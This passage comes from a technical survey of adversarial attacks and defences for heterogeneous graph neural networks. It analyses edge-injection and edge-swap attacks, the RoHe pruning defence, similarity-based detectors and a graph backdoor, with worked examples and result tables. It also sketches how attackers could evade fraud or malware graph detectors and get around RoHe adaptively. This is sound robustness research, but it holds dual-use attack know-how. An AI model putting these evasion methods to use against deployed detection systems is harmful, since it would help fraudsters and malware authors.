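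Blackknife also did more damage to SeHGNN than to HAN in six of nine combinations of dataset and budget. An attacker who replaces a paper's only subject controls everything the model learns through that relation, no matter how the model weights the routes. The same is true of HAN, so this cannot explain why SeHGNN did so much worse on ACM.

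## What makes graphs with many node and relation types harder to defend?

Many defences for homogeneous graphs look for edges between nodes that do not resemble each other. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, start from earlier findings that the most damaging attacks add edges between nodes with different features and labels. For every edge, their defence computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of the two ends:

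$$s_{uv}=\frac{h_u^{\top}h_v}{\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert h_v\rVert}$$

It then divides each score by the sum of the scores over the node's neighbours, so similar neighbours count for more, and removes the edges that look most suspicious by this measure.

Some theory supports the assumption. *How does Heterophily Impact Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simplified two-layer linear network. If nodes link to their own class at least as often as expected by chance, the paper proves, a change hurts the target only if it adds a link to another class or removes one to the same class. The rule can reverse when most links join nodes of different classes. In a graph with three classes, for example, the target might have three edges and the node at the other end of the new edge ten. If fewer than one edge in twelve then joins nodes of the same class, the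 harmful change is to add a neighbour from the target's own class. A filter that removes dissimilar neighbours would keep that edge.

Both the defence and the theorem assume that the two ends of an edge are comparable, which is often untrue in a heterogeneous graph.

### A paper need not resemble its author

A paper's features may be word counts from its abstract, while an author may have no features at all. In the ACM and DBLP data that *HeTa* uses, nodes without features receive one-hot vectors, each with a single 1 in a position unique to that node. In the Aminer data used by Zhang and colleagues, a bibliographic graph of papers, authors and references, one-hot vectors are the only features. Any two different one-hot vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, so this measure cannot distinguish genuine edges from false ones. In the first layer, GNNGUARD's normalisation would divide zero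 by zero.

Only papers have labels in ACM, so a defender also can't judge a paper–author edge by whether its two nodes share a class. The defender can instead check whether the author's other papers belong to the target paper's field, as they usually do in the clean graph. But most of those papers have no known label. When Li and colleagues classify DBLP papers, they train on 800 of 14,328. If those 800 are a random sample, an author with five papers has a 75% chance of having no labelled paper. The defender would then have to use predicted labels, and the ten models Li and colleagues tested were right about only 73% of DBLP papers on average before any attack.

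Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted three detectors designed for homogeneous graphs. One compares features, and the other two compare predicted class probabilities, which an author node does not have if the model only classifies papers. Li and colleagues therefore redefined a node's neighbours as the closest nodes of its own type. For an ACM paper, these are the papers that share an author or a subject with it.

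This makes the comparison possible, but it connects nodes through hubs, which can give them many neighbours. An average ACM subject gives a paper about 52. The feature-based detector raises an alarm if even one neighbour is too dissimilar, and Li and colleagues allow fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 nodes. If the comparisons are independent, a genuine neighbour may then fall below the similarity threshold only about once in 52,000 comparisons. With three neighbours, once in 3,000 would be acceptable. The defender therefore has to set a more lenient threshold for larger neighbourhoods, which also makes false neighbours harder to detect.

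An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that similarity can be a weak signal of an attack even where the defender can compute it. When they switched off the part of Blackknife that favours similar neighbours, most of the edges it added on ACM and DBLP still passed a cosine similarity check. However, the attack could only choose from the 5% of candidates most similar to the target's existing neighbours, so it had little chance to add an obvious mismatch.

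### Why does each relation need its own threshold?

Whether a node has an unusual number of edges depends on the relation. In the version of ACM that Zhao and colleagues use, the average author has 1.7 papers and the average subject has 53. In their version of DBLP, the average term appears in 11 papers and the average conference has 716. A rule that flags every node with more than 50 edges would flag an average ACM subject but miss an author with 40 papers, about 24 times the average for authors.

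The same is true of labels. In the clean IMDB graph, films that share an actor have different genres 37% of the time, whereas co-authors in DBLP work in different fields only 1% of the time. An actor with 40% of their films in other genres is therefore ordinary, but a DBLP paper with 40% of its authors from other fields would be very unusual.

Gao and colleagues therefore use a separate similarity cutoff for each relation when they test a pruning defence. They set it at the fifth percentile of the similarities on existing edges in the clean graph, so the defender needs a graph known to be clean, and 5% of genuine edges fall below the cutoff. In their experiment, they apply the filter only to the edges that the attack added, but a real defender does not know which edges these are. Applied to every edge in the ACM graph of Zhao and colleagues, the filter would remove about 500 genuine paper–author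 edges and 150 paper–subject edges. A paper that loses its only subject has no other papers as neighbours under PSP.

Setting the cutoffs also becomes harder as the number of relations grows. ACM has two relations, but the Freebase graph of Li and colleagues has 18, and some are so much more common than others that the entropy of their distribution is 2.63 bits, about the same as for six equally common relations. The defender would have to estimate some cutoffs from comparatively few edges. Freebase also has no node features, so the cutoffs would have to be based on something other than feature similarity.

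### An attacker can choose the relation

A defender has to protect every relation at the target because an attacker needs only one that works. Li and colleagues also tested a single-relation version of GHAttack, which uses whichever relation does the most damage on a validation set. Comparing it with the full attack shows how much an attacker gains from being able to choose among relations. The next table gives the average Micro-F1 of the ten victims after five changes in the white-box setting. The last two columns give the relative drop in the score when the attack can use every relation instead of one.

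| Targets | One relation | All relations | Reduction, white-box | Reduction, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM papers | 41.6 | 36.1 | 13% | 17% |
| IMDB films | 21.7 | 15.0 | 31% | 28% |
| DBLP papers | 24.0 | 15.8 | 34% | 33% |
| DBLP authors | 23.3 | 22.3 | 4% | 10% |
| Freebase books | 34.0 | 24.6 | 28% | 19% |
| Freebase books, noisy graph | 31.4 | 23.0 | 27% | 20% |

The average reduction is 22.8% in the white-box setting (6.5 points of Micro-F1 in absolute terms) and 21.4% in transfer attacks.

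The two DBLP rows are the most informative because they come from the same graph. Access to every relation lowers the score by a third for papers, which have three relations, but by only 4% for authors, which have one. The number of relations at the target is the most obvious explanation, although the classes and test nodes also differ between the two tasks.

The experiment does not show how the full attack distributes its changes across relations. It can pick a different relation for each target, and it can also spread five changes over several relations for the same target. Checking each relation separately might reveal changes concentrated in one relation. If the changes are spread out, each relation may show only one or two, and the defender would have to combine weak evidence from all of them.

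The single-relation results also show that protecting only some relations achieves little. An attacker confined to one relation reduces the models' accuracy on DBLP papers from 73% to 24%, which is only eight points higher than when the attacker can use all three. Securing the other two relations would therefore not help much. The defender would have to secure the relation the attacker prefers, and the attacker could then switch to the next best one.

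In *HeTa*, removing the author–paper relation from the ACM graph generally hurt the tested models' performance most, by up to 23.6%, so a defender with limited resources might start by checking authorship links.

However, removing a relation measures how much a model needs its genuine edges, not how much harm false edges can do. HGAttack reduced HAN's score on ACM from 91% to 16% with a single change, a far larger drop than any model in *HeTa* showed without author–paper edges. The two studies use different versions of ACM, but the gap is large enough to suggest that false edges do more harm than missing ones. A defender with good reason to distrust one relation at a particular node may do better to ignore it there.

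### Metapaths that share a relation share a weak point

Several metapaths provide independent evidence about a node only if they use different relations. In ACM, the paper-subject-paper (PSP) metapath helps HAN withstand the false authorship edges that Zhang and colleagues add, because it doesn't use authorship edges, but DBLP has no metapath that avoids the attacked relation.

Their results on Aminer show that an untouched metapath gives only limited protection. They used the metapaths PAP and PRP, where PRP joins papers through a shared reference, and changed only paper–reference edges, which left PAP intact. One false edge lowered HAN's score by 40 points on ACM, 54 on Aminer and 61 on DBLP. The loss on Aminer was closer to that on DBLP, where every metapath was exposed, than to that on ACM. Aminer's lack of informative features may have contributed.

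The small graph shows why one untouched metapath may not be enough to protect a target. After the attack on p1, the average under PAP is −0.91. If every paper in p1's subject belongs to p1's field, the average under PSP is +1, and HAN classifies p1 correctly as long as PSP has more than 48% of the weight. But in the real ACM graph, 34% of the papers that share a subject with a target have a different label. Counting these as −1 lowers the PSP average to +0.32, and PSP then needs more than 74% of the weight. HAN uses the same metapath weights for the whole graph, so it cannot raise PSP's weight just for p1.

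The number of relations at the target therefore indicates the number of independent views better than the number of metapaths does. ACM papers and IMDB films have two relations each, DBLP papers have three, and DBLP authors have one. To corrupt every view, an attacker must add at least one false edge per relation, which means at least two for an ACM paper and at least one for a DBLP author.

In DBLP, information about conferences and terms reaches authors only through their papers, so no choice of metapaths can avoid relying on the author–paper edges that an attacker can add. This information improves classification accuracy. When Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on only the target and its immediate neighbours, it reached 92% accuracy on ACM but 79% on DBLP. Models that also use more distant nodes typically exceed 90% on DBLP.

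### How much do the types protect?

Node and edge types also restrict the attacker. For example, an authorship edge can only join an author and a paper. Even so, a paper in the ACM dataset can have edges to 5,969 of the 8,993 other nodes, or 66%. The share is 64% for a film in IMDB and 55% for an author in DBLP. An attacker who needs one suitable hub can usually find it among these thousands of permitted nodes.

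Rules about the number of edges could be more useful. The ACM data used by Zhao and colleagues have 3,025 papers and 3,025 paper–subject edges, so each paper has exactly one subject unless some have none. IMDB likewise has as many film–director edges as films. If the database allows only one subject per paper, the defender can reject any edge that adds a second subject, without using machine learning. The attacker would then have to replace the real subject, as Blackknife does, or attack through the authors, whose number varies from paper to paper.

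Defenders can also look for implausible links, for example with a link predictor like the one GHAttack uses to check its own edges. But on average GHAttack did slightly more damage on ACM than HGAttack, which has no such check. Evidently, many harmful edges can pass a link predictor, or at least the one the attacker trained.

An attacker who changes only edges cannot alter the target's own features, so a model can also use those as evidence. Zhu and colleagues recommend processing a node's own vector separately from those of its neighbours. They proved that an attack does less harm to their simplified network when the node's own vector gets more weight than in a standard layer, provided that links within a class are more common than chance. In the small graph, HAN gives p1's own features only 1.5% of the weight under PAP. If they received half the weight and the other 65 papers shared the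 rest, the average would rise from −0.91 to +0.03, just enough for a correct prediction. Separate processing is not a complete solution, because RGCN already transforms a node's own vector separately and still fell to 32% on ACM under GHAttack.

### Which edges could a real attacker create?

The attack studies discussed here use public benchmarks, and none reports an attack on a deployed system. Li and colleagues say that attacking a real system would take substantial engineering work, and they chose not to publish their code. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier attacks on heterogeneous graphs, including work on Android malware detection, targeted methods other than graph neural networks.

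The best-documented single case is a laboratory attack in which Zhang and colleagues linked a paper on wireless communication to a prolific data-mining author, Jiawei Han. The added edge obeys the schema and breaks no limit on how many authors a paper can have. To create it in a real database, however, someone would have to submit a false author list or exploit a confusion between two people with similar names. A prominent researcher might notice an unfamiliar paper on his profile, but a false link to a less prolific author would attract less attention and could still do damage.

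Attacking a DBLP author through APCPA would be harder. Anyone can write a paper and put another person's name on it, but the attack would work only if the paper were linked to a conference in the wrong field, which requires the conference to accept it or the database to record it wrongly. APTPA runs through the paper's terms instead, which the writer can choose, so getting the paper into the database by any route would be enough.

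In fraud detection, some hubs are much easier to reach. A payment company might link accounts through the merchants they pay. A fraudster cannot make honest customers send money to a suspicious account, but can make a small purchase from a popular shop. Under the metapath account–merchant–account, that purchase makes all the shop's customers neighbours of the fraudulent account. The new edge would look normal because honest customers create the same kind of edge, and checking the records for forged entries would not find it because the purchase is real.

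Malware detection has a similar weakness if the graph links apps through the system functions they call. A developer can add a call to a function that thousands of harmless apps use, and the malware will still do the same thing. A model that has learned to ignore such common functions would be much less affected.

Deleting edges is usually harder than adding them. A fraudster cannot erase a payment from the company's records, and malware may stop working if its developer removes a function it needs. This makes Blackknife's swaps less realistic in these settings, although they are the hardest to detect by counting edges. The other attacks that Gao and colleagues tested change the degrees of their targets. An attacker who can only add edges cannot avoid this change, but a few extra purchases would hardly stand out in payment data, where honest customers vary widely in how many purchases they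 make.

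## How well does pruning unlikely metapath neighbours work?

Zhang and colleagues published a defence, RoHe (robust heterogeneous graph neural network), along with their attack. RoHe discards some of the metapath neighbours before HAN averages over them, without changing the graph's edges. For each target and metapath, it keeps a fixed number of neighbours, $T$, giving priority to those that a random walk is likely to reach and whose features resemble the target's.

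### From transition probabilities to a mask

RoHe first computes the transition probability $P_{ij}^{\Phi}$ from every node $i$ to every neighbour $j$ along each metapath $\Phi$. It then measures how similar their features are with the dot product of their projected vectors, $e_{ij}=h_i'^{\top}h'_j$. This replaces HAN's own attention score and removes one of its weaknesses, because the order of the neighbours now depends on the target. The two quantities together give a confidence score:

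$$s_{ij}^{\Phi}=\sigma\left(P_{ij}^{\Phi}\,e_{ij}\right)$$

The $T$ neighbours with the highest scores receive a mask value $m_{ij}^{\Phi}$ of 0, and all others receive $-\infty$. RoHe adds the mask to the similarity before the softmax:

$$\hat\alpha_{ij}^{\Phi}=\frac{\exp\left(m_{ij}^{\Phi}+e_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{k\in N_i^{\Phi}}\exp\left(m_{ik}^{\Phi}+e_{ik}\right)}$$

The exponential of $-\infty$ is zero, so a discarded neighbour has no influence, whereas soft attention always gives it some. HAN's second stage, attention over metapaths, is unchanged.

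The transition probability determines only which neighbours are kept. It does not appear in the final weights, so an improbable neighbour in the top $T$ counts as much as a probable one with the same features.

The dot product also protects the target's own features. Among vectors of equal length, the target's vector has the highest dot product with itself, so the target tends to stay in the top $T$ and receive the largest weight. An attacker who changes only edges cannot alter the target's features.

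Multiplying the similarity by the probability has a drawback when the similarity is negative, because a lower probability then raises the score. A false paper with a similarity of −1 and a probability of 1/192 gets −0.005 before $\sigma$ is applied, while a genuine paper with a similarity of −0.1 and a probability of 1/6 gets −0.017. If $\sigma$ is increasing, the false paper ranks higher.

### RoHe on the graph with 66 papers

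After the attacker links p1 to the prolific author a3, the transition probability is 65/192 for p1 itself, 32/192 each for p2 and p3, and 1/192 for each of the 63 false papers. If all features are identical, RoHe with $T=3$ keeps p1, p2 and p3 and gives each a third of the weight. The false papers' share falls from 95.5% in HAN to zero. A false paper would displace p2 only if its similarity to p1 were more than 32 times p2's.

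The result depends on $T$. With $T=5$, two false papers remain and receive 40% of the weight, and with $T=10$, seven remain and receive 70%. Even at $T=10$, pruning reduces how far HAN must score the genuine papers above the false ones to keep half of the weight on them, from about 3.0 points to $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.85.

RoHe also works against several hubs. If the attacker adds five authors like a3, a random walk ends at a false paper 70% of the time, so using the transition probabilities as weights would not protect p1. But each false paper has a probability of only 1/448, compared with 1/14 for p2 and for p3, so the genuine papers still rank first and the false share with $T=3$ remains zero.

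### The original tests

Zhang and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen test nodes on each of three datasets. They added false paper–author edges on ACM and DBLP and false paper–reference edges on Aminer. They also tested RoHe with only one of its two parts, either the pruning or the transition probability. The pruning-only version presumably ranks neighbours by similarity alone. The scores are Micro-F1 in percent:

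| Dataset | Model | No attack | 1 edge | 3 edges | 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | HAN | 92.6 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 24.0 |
| ACM | Pruning only | 92.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| ACM | Transition probability only | 94.0 | 90.0 | 56.4 | 30.4 |
| ACM | RoHe | 92.0 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 88.2 |
| DBLP | HAN | 94.2 | 33.2 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| DBLP | Pruning only | 86.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 | 70.2 |
| DBLP | Transition probability only | 94.4 | 76.0 | 36.0 | 22.0 |
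| DBLP | RoHe | 94.2 | 93.6 | 86.4 | 80.8 |
| Aminer | HAN | 88.2 | 34.6 | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| Aminer | Pruning only | 84.0 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.4 |
| Aminer | Transition probability only | 84.2 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 56.2 |
| Aminer | RoHe | 83.8 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 80.2 |

RoHe raised HAN's score by 64 points on ACM, 75 on DBLP and 70 on Aminer when the attacker added five false edges. For the wireless communication paper that the attacker had linked to Jiawei Han, it filtered out Han's 63 papers and gave the paper's true neighbours high confidence scores.

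The transition probability alone protected ACM papers well against one false edge but hardly at all against five. The same happens in the small graph, where false papers dominate even the random walk once there are five prolific false authors. Pruning provides most of the protection against five false edges. Pruning without the transition probability reached 87.0% on ACM, about one percentage point below the full method.

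The transition probability matters more on DBLP, where pruning by similarity alone lowered the score by eight points even without an attack. The average DBLP author has over a thousand neighbours under APCPA, and the most similar ones are evidently not always the most useful.

With five false edges, RoHe still lost 13 points on DBLP, compared with 4 points on ACM. DBLP's longer metapaths may explain the difference. In the earlier example of an author with five papers at one conference, a single false paper from another conference leaves each genuine APCPA neighbour five times as probable as each false one. But if the attacker adds five such papers, half of all walks lead to the other conference, so genuine and false neighbours are equally probable and RoHe can distinguish them only by their features.

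A simple filter based on feature similarity came within four points of RoHe on ACM and within one on DBLP at this budget, which means that transition probabilities are not needed for much of the protection on these two datasets. Aminer has no informative features for such a filter to compare, but RoHe can use the vectors the network learns for each node.

The attack in these tests was probably not adaptive. BUPT-GAMMA's code has a separate notebook for attacking RoHe, but the attack's surrogate, a GCN on one projection, contains no pruning. On ACM, the pruning-only version also scored higher with five false edges than with one. An attacker allowed up to five edges can do at least as much harm as one allowed a single edge, so the attack was not finding the edges that would hurt this version most.

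Zhang and colleagues also linked targets to random nodes. RoHe's score dropped only slightly as they added more of these edges. Simpler similarity filters did about as well on some measures, probably because random neighbours often look different from the target.

### Choosing how many neighbours to keep

Zhang and colleagues varied $T$ from 5 to 50 for APCPA on DBLP and got the best results at an intermediate value. A small $T$ discards useful neighbours, while a large $T$ keeps more false ones. Even $T = 50$ keeps only about 4% of an average author's neighbours.

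A fixed $T$ suits some targets better than others, because the limit is the same for a paper with three genuine neighbours as for one with 50. If $T$ is 10, the first paper can keep up to seven false neighbours, however low their scores are. The defender also has to choose a $T$ for each metapath, since DBLP authors have far fewer neighbours under APA than under APCPA or APTPA.

The loss of accuracy on clean graphs varies by dataset. On Aminer, RoHe lowered HAN's score from 88.2% to 83.8%. Later studies found losses of at most 1.5 points on ACM and less than a point for DBLP authors. The loss was larger on IMDB, where Li and colleagues measured 59.8% for HAN and 53.6% with RoHe. Zhao and colleagues report 59.0% and 49.2%, but the second figure may be a misprint, because it is lower than most of RoHe's scores under attack in the same study.

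### Smaller gains on MAGNN and GTN

RoHe can also prune the neighbours of other metapath-based models. GTN already needs so much memory that Zhang and colleagues could add only the transition probability, without the pruning. Micro-F1 with five false edges changed as follows:

| Dataset | Model | Undefended | Defended | Defended, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | MAGNN | 58.9 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
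| ACM | GTN | 30.2 | 65.6 | 93.2 |
| DBLP | MAGNN | 41.6 | 68.2 | 89.8 |
| DBLP | GTN | 12.8 | 17.2 | 95.0 |

On ACM, MAGNN gained less than HAN only because it had lost less under attack, and its defended score was the highest of the three models. On DBLP, MAGNN remained 22 points below its clean score. GTN gained almost nothing on DBLP, as expected from the ablation, in which the transition probability alone left HAN at 22.0%.

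### False neighbours with few papers

RoHe's ranking penalises neighbours reached through a hub, so an attacker can evade it better by choosing authors with few papers. If a false author has written only one other paper, a walker from p1 reaches that paper with probability 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. The probability is the same for p2 or p3, so it no longer distinguishes genuine neighbours from false ones.

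The false paper can even rank first. Suppose p1's two real authors had each written 20 papers and shared only p1. Each of their other papers would have a probability of 1/60, and the false paper would be ten times as probable. An attack that adds an obscure false author is therefore easier against a paper by productive researchers than against one by newcomers.

Zhao and colleagues found that RoHe was much less effective against FGA than against two other attacks on the ACM dataset. RoHe scored 91.0% without an attack. With three edge changes, it scored 90.4% under Zhang and colleagues' attack, 89.8% under HGAttack and 76.0% under FGA, although FGA was usually the weakest of the three against undefended models. Zhao and colleagues attribute FGA's success against RoHe to its greater use of low-degree nodes, whereas HGAttack relied on hubs, which RoHe's ranking penalises.

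With a single change under FGA, RoHe scored 81.0% and plain HAN scored 76.2%. The defence therefore added about five points against this attack, compared with 74 points against HGAttack. FGA's results also fluctuated, with RoHe's score rising back to 84.8% at five changes. FGA did not take RoHe into account when it chose low-degree authors, so an attacker who deliberately looked for them might do more damage.

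Even so, attacking through authors with few papers is less efficient than attacking plain HAN through a hub. Each author adds only one or a few papers as false neighbours, so the attacker needs several edges to outnumber the genuine ones. But most authors in ACM have few papers, so the attacker has many to choose from.

All three attacks in this study chose edges using surrogate models without RoHe's mask, so none was adaptive. On DBLP, HGAttack with five changes lowered RoHe from 92.6% to 84.6%, while HAN fell to 10.4%. On IMDB, it left RoHe at 42.4% and HAN at 11.6%.

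### Attacks with access to RoHe itself

Li and colleagues gave several attacks direct access to the defended model. Their own attack, GHAttack, trained its generator against RoHe and could add or delete up to five edges per target. Micro-F1 changed as follows:

| Targets | HAN, no attack | HAN, attacked | RoHe, no attack | RoHe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM papers | 90.0 | 18.1 | 88.5 | 82.6 |
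| DBLP papers | 71.5 | 6.3 | 70.4 | 65.0 |
| DBLP authors | 89.8 | 12.8 | 90.6 | 80.4 |
| IMDB films | 59.8 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 33.8 |
| Freebase books | 68.9 | 25.4 | 67.3 | 52.1 |
| Freebase books, noisy graph | 74.6 | 23.7 | 75.6 | 50.8 |

RoHe was by far the most robust of the ten victim models on every dataset. It lost between five and six points on both DBLP papers and ACM, although it scored 65% on the first and 83% on the second. It lost more on IMDB, where it fell 20 points, and on Freebase, where it fell 15 points on the original graph and 25 on the noisy one.

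IMDB has few hubs for the transition probability to penalise, so a typical false neighbour is about as probable as a genuine one. Freebase has no node features, so RoHe has to judge similarity from learned vectors. In the noisy version, Li and colleagues also replaced a tenth of the edges with random ones before training, which makes the genuine neighbourhood less reliable.

These white-box tests are the closest that any of the studies comes to an adaptive test of RoHe. The attacker had the defended model's parameters and gradients, but none of the attacks was designed to get around the mask. A rough comparison using HGAttack suggests that access to the model helped the attacker little. With five changes on ACM, RoHe lost 1.6 points in Zhao and colleagues' grey-box test and 5.2 points in the white-box test. For DBLP authors, the losses were 8.0 and 7.8 points.

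One reason may be that the mask hides useful gradients. Return to the case in which p1's real authors have written 20 papers each, and let the edge to an obscure false author have a strength $w$ between 0 and 1. With equal features, the false author's other paper becomes more probable than a genuine neighbour when

$$\frac{w}{1+w}>\frac{1}{20}$$

which means that $w$ exceeds about 0.05. Below this value the false paper is outside the top $T$, provided that genuine papers fill all the places, and it has no influence. The derivative at $w=0$ is therefore exactly zero, even though adding the edge would put the false paper near the top of the ranking. Above the threshold the derivative is zero again, because the final weights depend on features and not on $w$.

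As written, RoHe's equations therefore provide no gradient along that metapath for an attack to use. An implementation can supply one, for example by multiplying each neighbour's vector by its edge strength, but that gradient may not identify the most harmful edges. This makes high accuracy under a gradient attack weaker evidence of robustness for RoHe than for a model without a mask.

An adaptive attacker could get around this pruning by replacing the hard cut-off at $T$ with a smooth one during the search, and by restricting the candidates to authors who have few papers and whose features suit the attack. It would be simpler to test every possible change. A paper in ACM has 5,969 possible single changes, so choosing five edges one after another takes about 30,000 evaluations of the model per target. That is slow for thousands of targets but feasible for a few. None of the studies reports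 testing such an attack.

### Replacing the genuine neighbours

Blackknife swaps edges, deleting a genuine one for every false one that it adds. Gao and colleagues tested it against RoHe with three swaps per target and allowed the other attacks six single changes. The success rates, in percent, are shown beside those for plain HAN:

| Attack | ACM: HAN | ACM: RoHe | DBLP: HAN | DBLP: RoHe | IMDB: HAN | IMDB: RoHe |
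|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackknife | 76.3 | 68.5 | 72.5 | 61.3 | 60.2 | 66.2 |
| HGAttack | 42.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| GHAttack | 29.7 | 56.0 | 25.2 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 42.2 |
| RL-S2V | 11.5 | 14.7 | 22.8 | 43.3 | 10.0 | 20.3 |

The Blackknife attack changed between 61% and 69% of RoHe's correct predictions to wrong ones, without using any knowledge of the defence. RoHe lowered the attack's success rate by 8 points on ACM and 11 on DBLP but did not help on IMDB.

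Swaps are effective because RoHe can only select from the neighbours still in the graph. In the small graph, suppose the attacker replaces author a2 with a3, which removes paper p3 from p1's neighbourhood. With $T=3$ and equal features, RoHe keeps p1, p2 and one false paper to fill the third place. If the attacker also replaces a1 with another author of 63 papers in the wrong field, p1 is the only genuine neighbour left, and RoHe keeps it and two false papers. If papers in p1's field count as +1 and papers in the wrong field as −1, the average falls from +1 to +0.33 after the first swap and to −0.33 after the second.

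If the attacker had added the same two prolific authors without deleting anything, RoHe would still have kept p1, p2 and p3, and the average would have stayed at +1. The deletions cause the error by removing the neighbours that would have outranked the false ones.

The subject edge is even easier to exploit. Swapping an ACM paper's only subject replaces every neighbour under PSP except the paper itself. All papers with the new subject have the same transition probability, so RoHe can rank them only by their features.

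A minimum confidence score could help, because RoHe could then leave places empty and rely more on the target's own features. But the scores of genuine neighbours vary with the number of papers their authors have written. In the examples above, genuine neighbours have transition probabilities from 1/6 to 1/60, so a threshold strict enough to stop false papers for one target would discard genuine ones for another.

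Swapping cannot explain all the results in the table, since RoHe also did worse than plain HAN against GHAttack and RL-S2V on every dataset. HGAttack's success rate on ACM was 34%, whereas the scores in Zhao and colleagues' study imply about 2% with five changes. If the similarity limit that Gao and colleagues place on new edges applied to all four attacks, it may be responsible, because it would exclude many of the obvious mismatches that RoHe is good at removing. GHAttack's success rate on ACM had a standard deviation of 30 points over three runs, so it is weak evidence about RoHe.

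In the white-box test on ACM, GHAttack had full access to RoHe and changed five edges, but the scores imply that it overturned only about 7% of correct predictions. Blackknife overturned 68.5% with three swaps and no access to RoHe. The studies used different data and allowed different edges to be changed, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the white-box test probably did not find the most damaging attack on RoHe.

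### A backdoor that the pruning does not remove

*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested RoHe against an attack on the training data, which RoHe was not designed to stop. The attacker connects some training nodes to a chosen trigger node and gives them false labels, so the model learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's class. RoHe lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to 97.3% on ACM, from 100% to 99.9% on DBLP and from 91.0% to 89.3% on IMDB. The attacker did not know which model the victim would use, so this was not an adaptive test either.

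RoHe's ranking is poorly suited to catching this trigger. Chen and colleagues pick a node at the edge of the network, which usually has few connections, because a well-connected node would blur the signal. In the version of the attack they used here, the attacker later activates the backdoor with a copy of the trigger connected only to the target. A random walk reaches this copy easily, so its transition probability is high and RoHe is unlikely to discard it.

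## What other defences have been tried on heterogeneous graphs?

Few defences besides RoHe were built for HGNNs. Li and colleagues wrote that no defence had been designed specifically to resist evasion attacks on HGNNs, although they included RoHe among their victim models. Most other defences come from work on homogeneous graphs. Some delete suspicious neighbours, some only flag suspected attacks, and others change how the model is trained.

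### Filtering neighbours by shared words

Jaccard pruning removes a neighbour whose features overlap too little with the target's. If $W_i$ is the set of words in paper $i$, the similarity of two papers is

$$J_{ij}=\frac{|W_i\cap W_j|}{|W_i\cup W_j|}$$

Two abstracts that each contain 50 distinct words have a similarity of 20/80, or 0.25, if they share 20 words, and 5/95, or about 0.05, if they share five. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the first pair and cut the second.

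Zhang and colleagues applied this filter to HAN, along with two other defences from homogeneous graphs. SimP adapts a network designed to preserve feature similarity between nodes. GGCL represents nodes as Gaussian distributions, whose spread is meant to absorb the effect of false neighbours. The Micro-F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Defence | No attack | 1 edge | 3 edges | 5 edges | Plain HAN, 5 edges |
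|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Jaccard | 91.8 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 84.8 | 24.0 |
| ACM | SimP | 89.8 | 74.6 | 47.6 | 35.8 | 24.0 |
| ACM | GGCL | 90.2 | 26.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| DBLP | Jaccard | 93.4 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 6.0 |
| DBLP | SimP | 94.2 | 79.0 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 6.0 |
| DBLP | GGCL | 91.4 | 68.4 | 46.4 | 34.4 | 6.0 |
| Aminer | GGCL | 80.8 | 27.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

Jaccard pruning was by far the best of the three defences, and it lowered the score on clean data by less than a point. Neither Jaccard nor SimP can run on Aminer, because the dataset has no informative features to compare. GGCL did worse than no defence on ACM and Aminer. A method that tolerates a few odd neighbours is poorly suited to hubs, because hubs can make false neighbours the majority.

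For the same reason, a filter that works on metapath neighbours has to be very accurate. In the small graph, the false author a3 adds 63 false papers to three genuine ones. With equal weights, the filter has to remove at least 61 of the 63, or 97%, to leave the genuine papers in the majority. If it misses one in ten, about six remain and hold two thirds of the weight. Jaccard's score of 84.8% with five false edges therefore suggests that most of the false neighbours in this test shared very few words with their targets. The attacker had no reason to choose more similar neighbours, because its surrogate contained no filter.

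To clean the graph itself, a defender has to trace a suspicious link in a projection back to real edges. When Chen and colleagues tested pruning defences against backdoors, they pruned subgraphs built from metapaths, then deleted all the edges in the original graph that joined the two ends of each pruned link. This can delete many genuine edges. If the filter rejects all 63 links between p1 and a3's papers, and the defender deletes every edge on those routes, a3 loses its 63 genuine papers along with the false one, even though deleting only the edge between p1 and a3 would be enough.

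### Detectors that flag a target

The three detectors that Li and colleagues adapted delete nothing and only flag suspicious targets. One uses Jaccard similarity, and the other two compare predicted class probabilities. If $p_v$ holds the probabilities for node $v$, first-order proximity is the average disagreement between the target and its neighbours,

$$D_1(v)=\frac{1}{|N_v|}\sum_{u\in N_v}\mathrm{KL}(p_v\,\|\,p_u)$$

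where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Second-order proximity averages the same divergence over pairs of neighbours and ignores the target. A high value of either raises the alarm.

Both averages have a blind spot for hubs. Suppose there are two fields and the model is 90% sure of every paper's field, so that two papers assigned to different fields have a divergence of $0.8\ln 9$, or 1.76. On the clean graph p1, p2 and p3 agree and both measures are zero. Suppose an attack then moves p1 into the wrong field, where it agrees with all its false neighbours:

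| Other papers by the false author | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 63 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Four false papers are enough to outweigh the three genuine ones in HAN. Adding more makes the attack harder to detect, because the predictions for p1 and its neighbours become more similar. Second-order proximity keeps more of the signal, since it does not depend on the target's own prediction.

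Li and colleagues report the average Micro-F1 of their ten victim models, with five changes per target, in the white-box setting. The results for GHAttack were:

| Targets | No attack | Attack, no detector | Jaccard | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM papers | 90.8 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| IMDB films | 59.9 | 15.0 | 29.2 | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| DBLP papers | 73.4 | 15.8 | 39.3 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
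| DBLP authors | 91.0 | 22.3 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| Freebase books | 70.1 | 24.6 | no features | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| Freebase books, noisy graph | 73.9 | 23.0 | no features | 44.7 | 46.2 |
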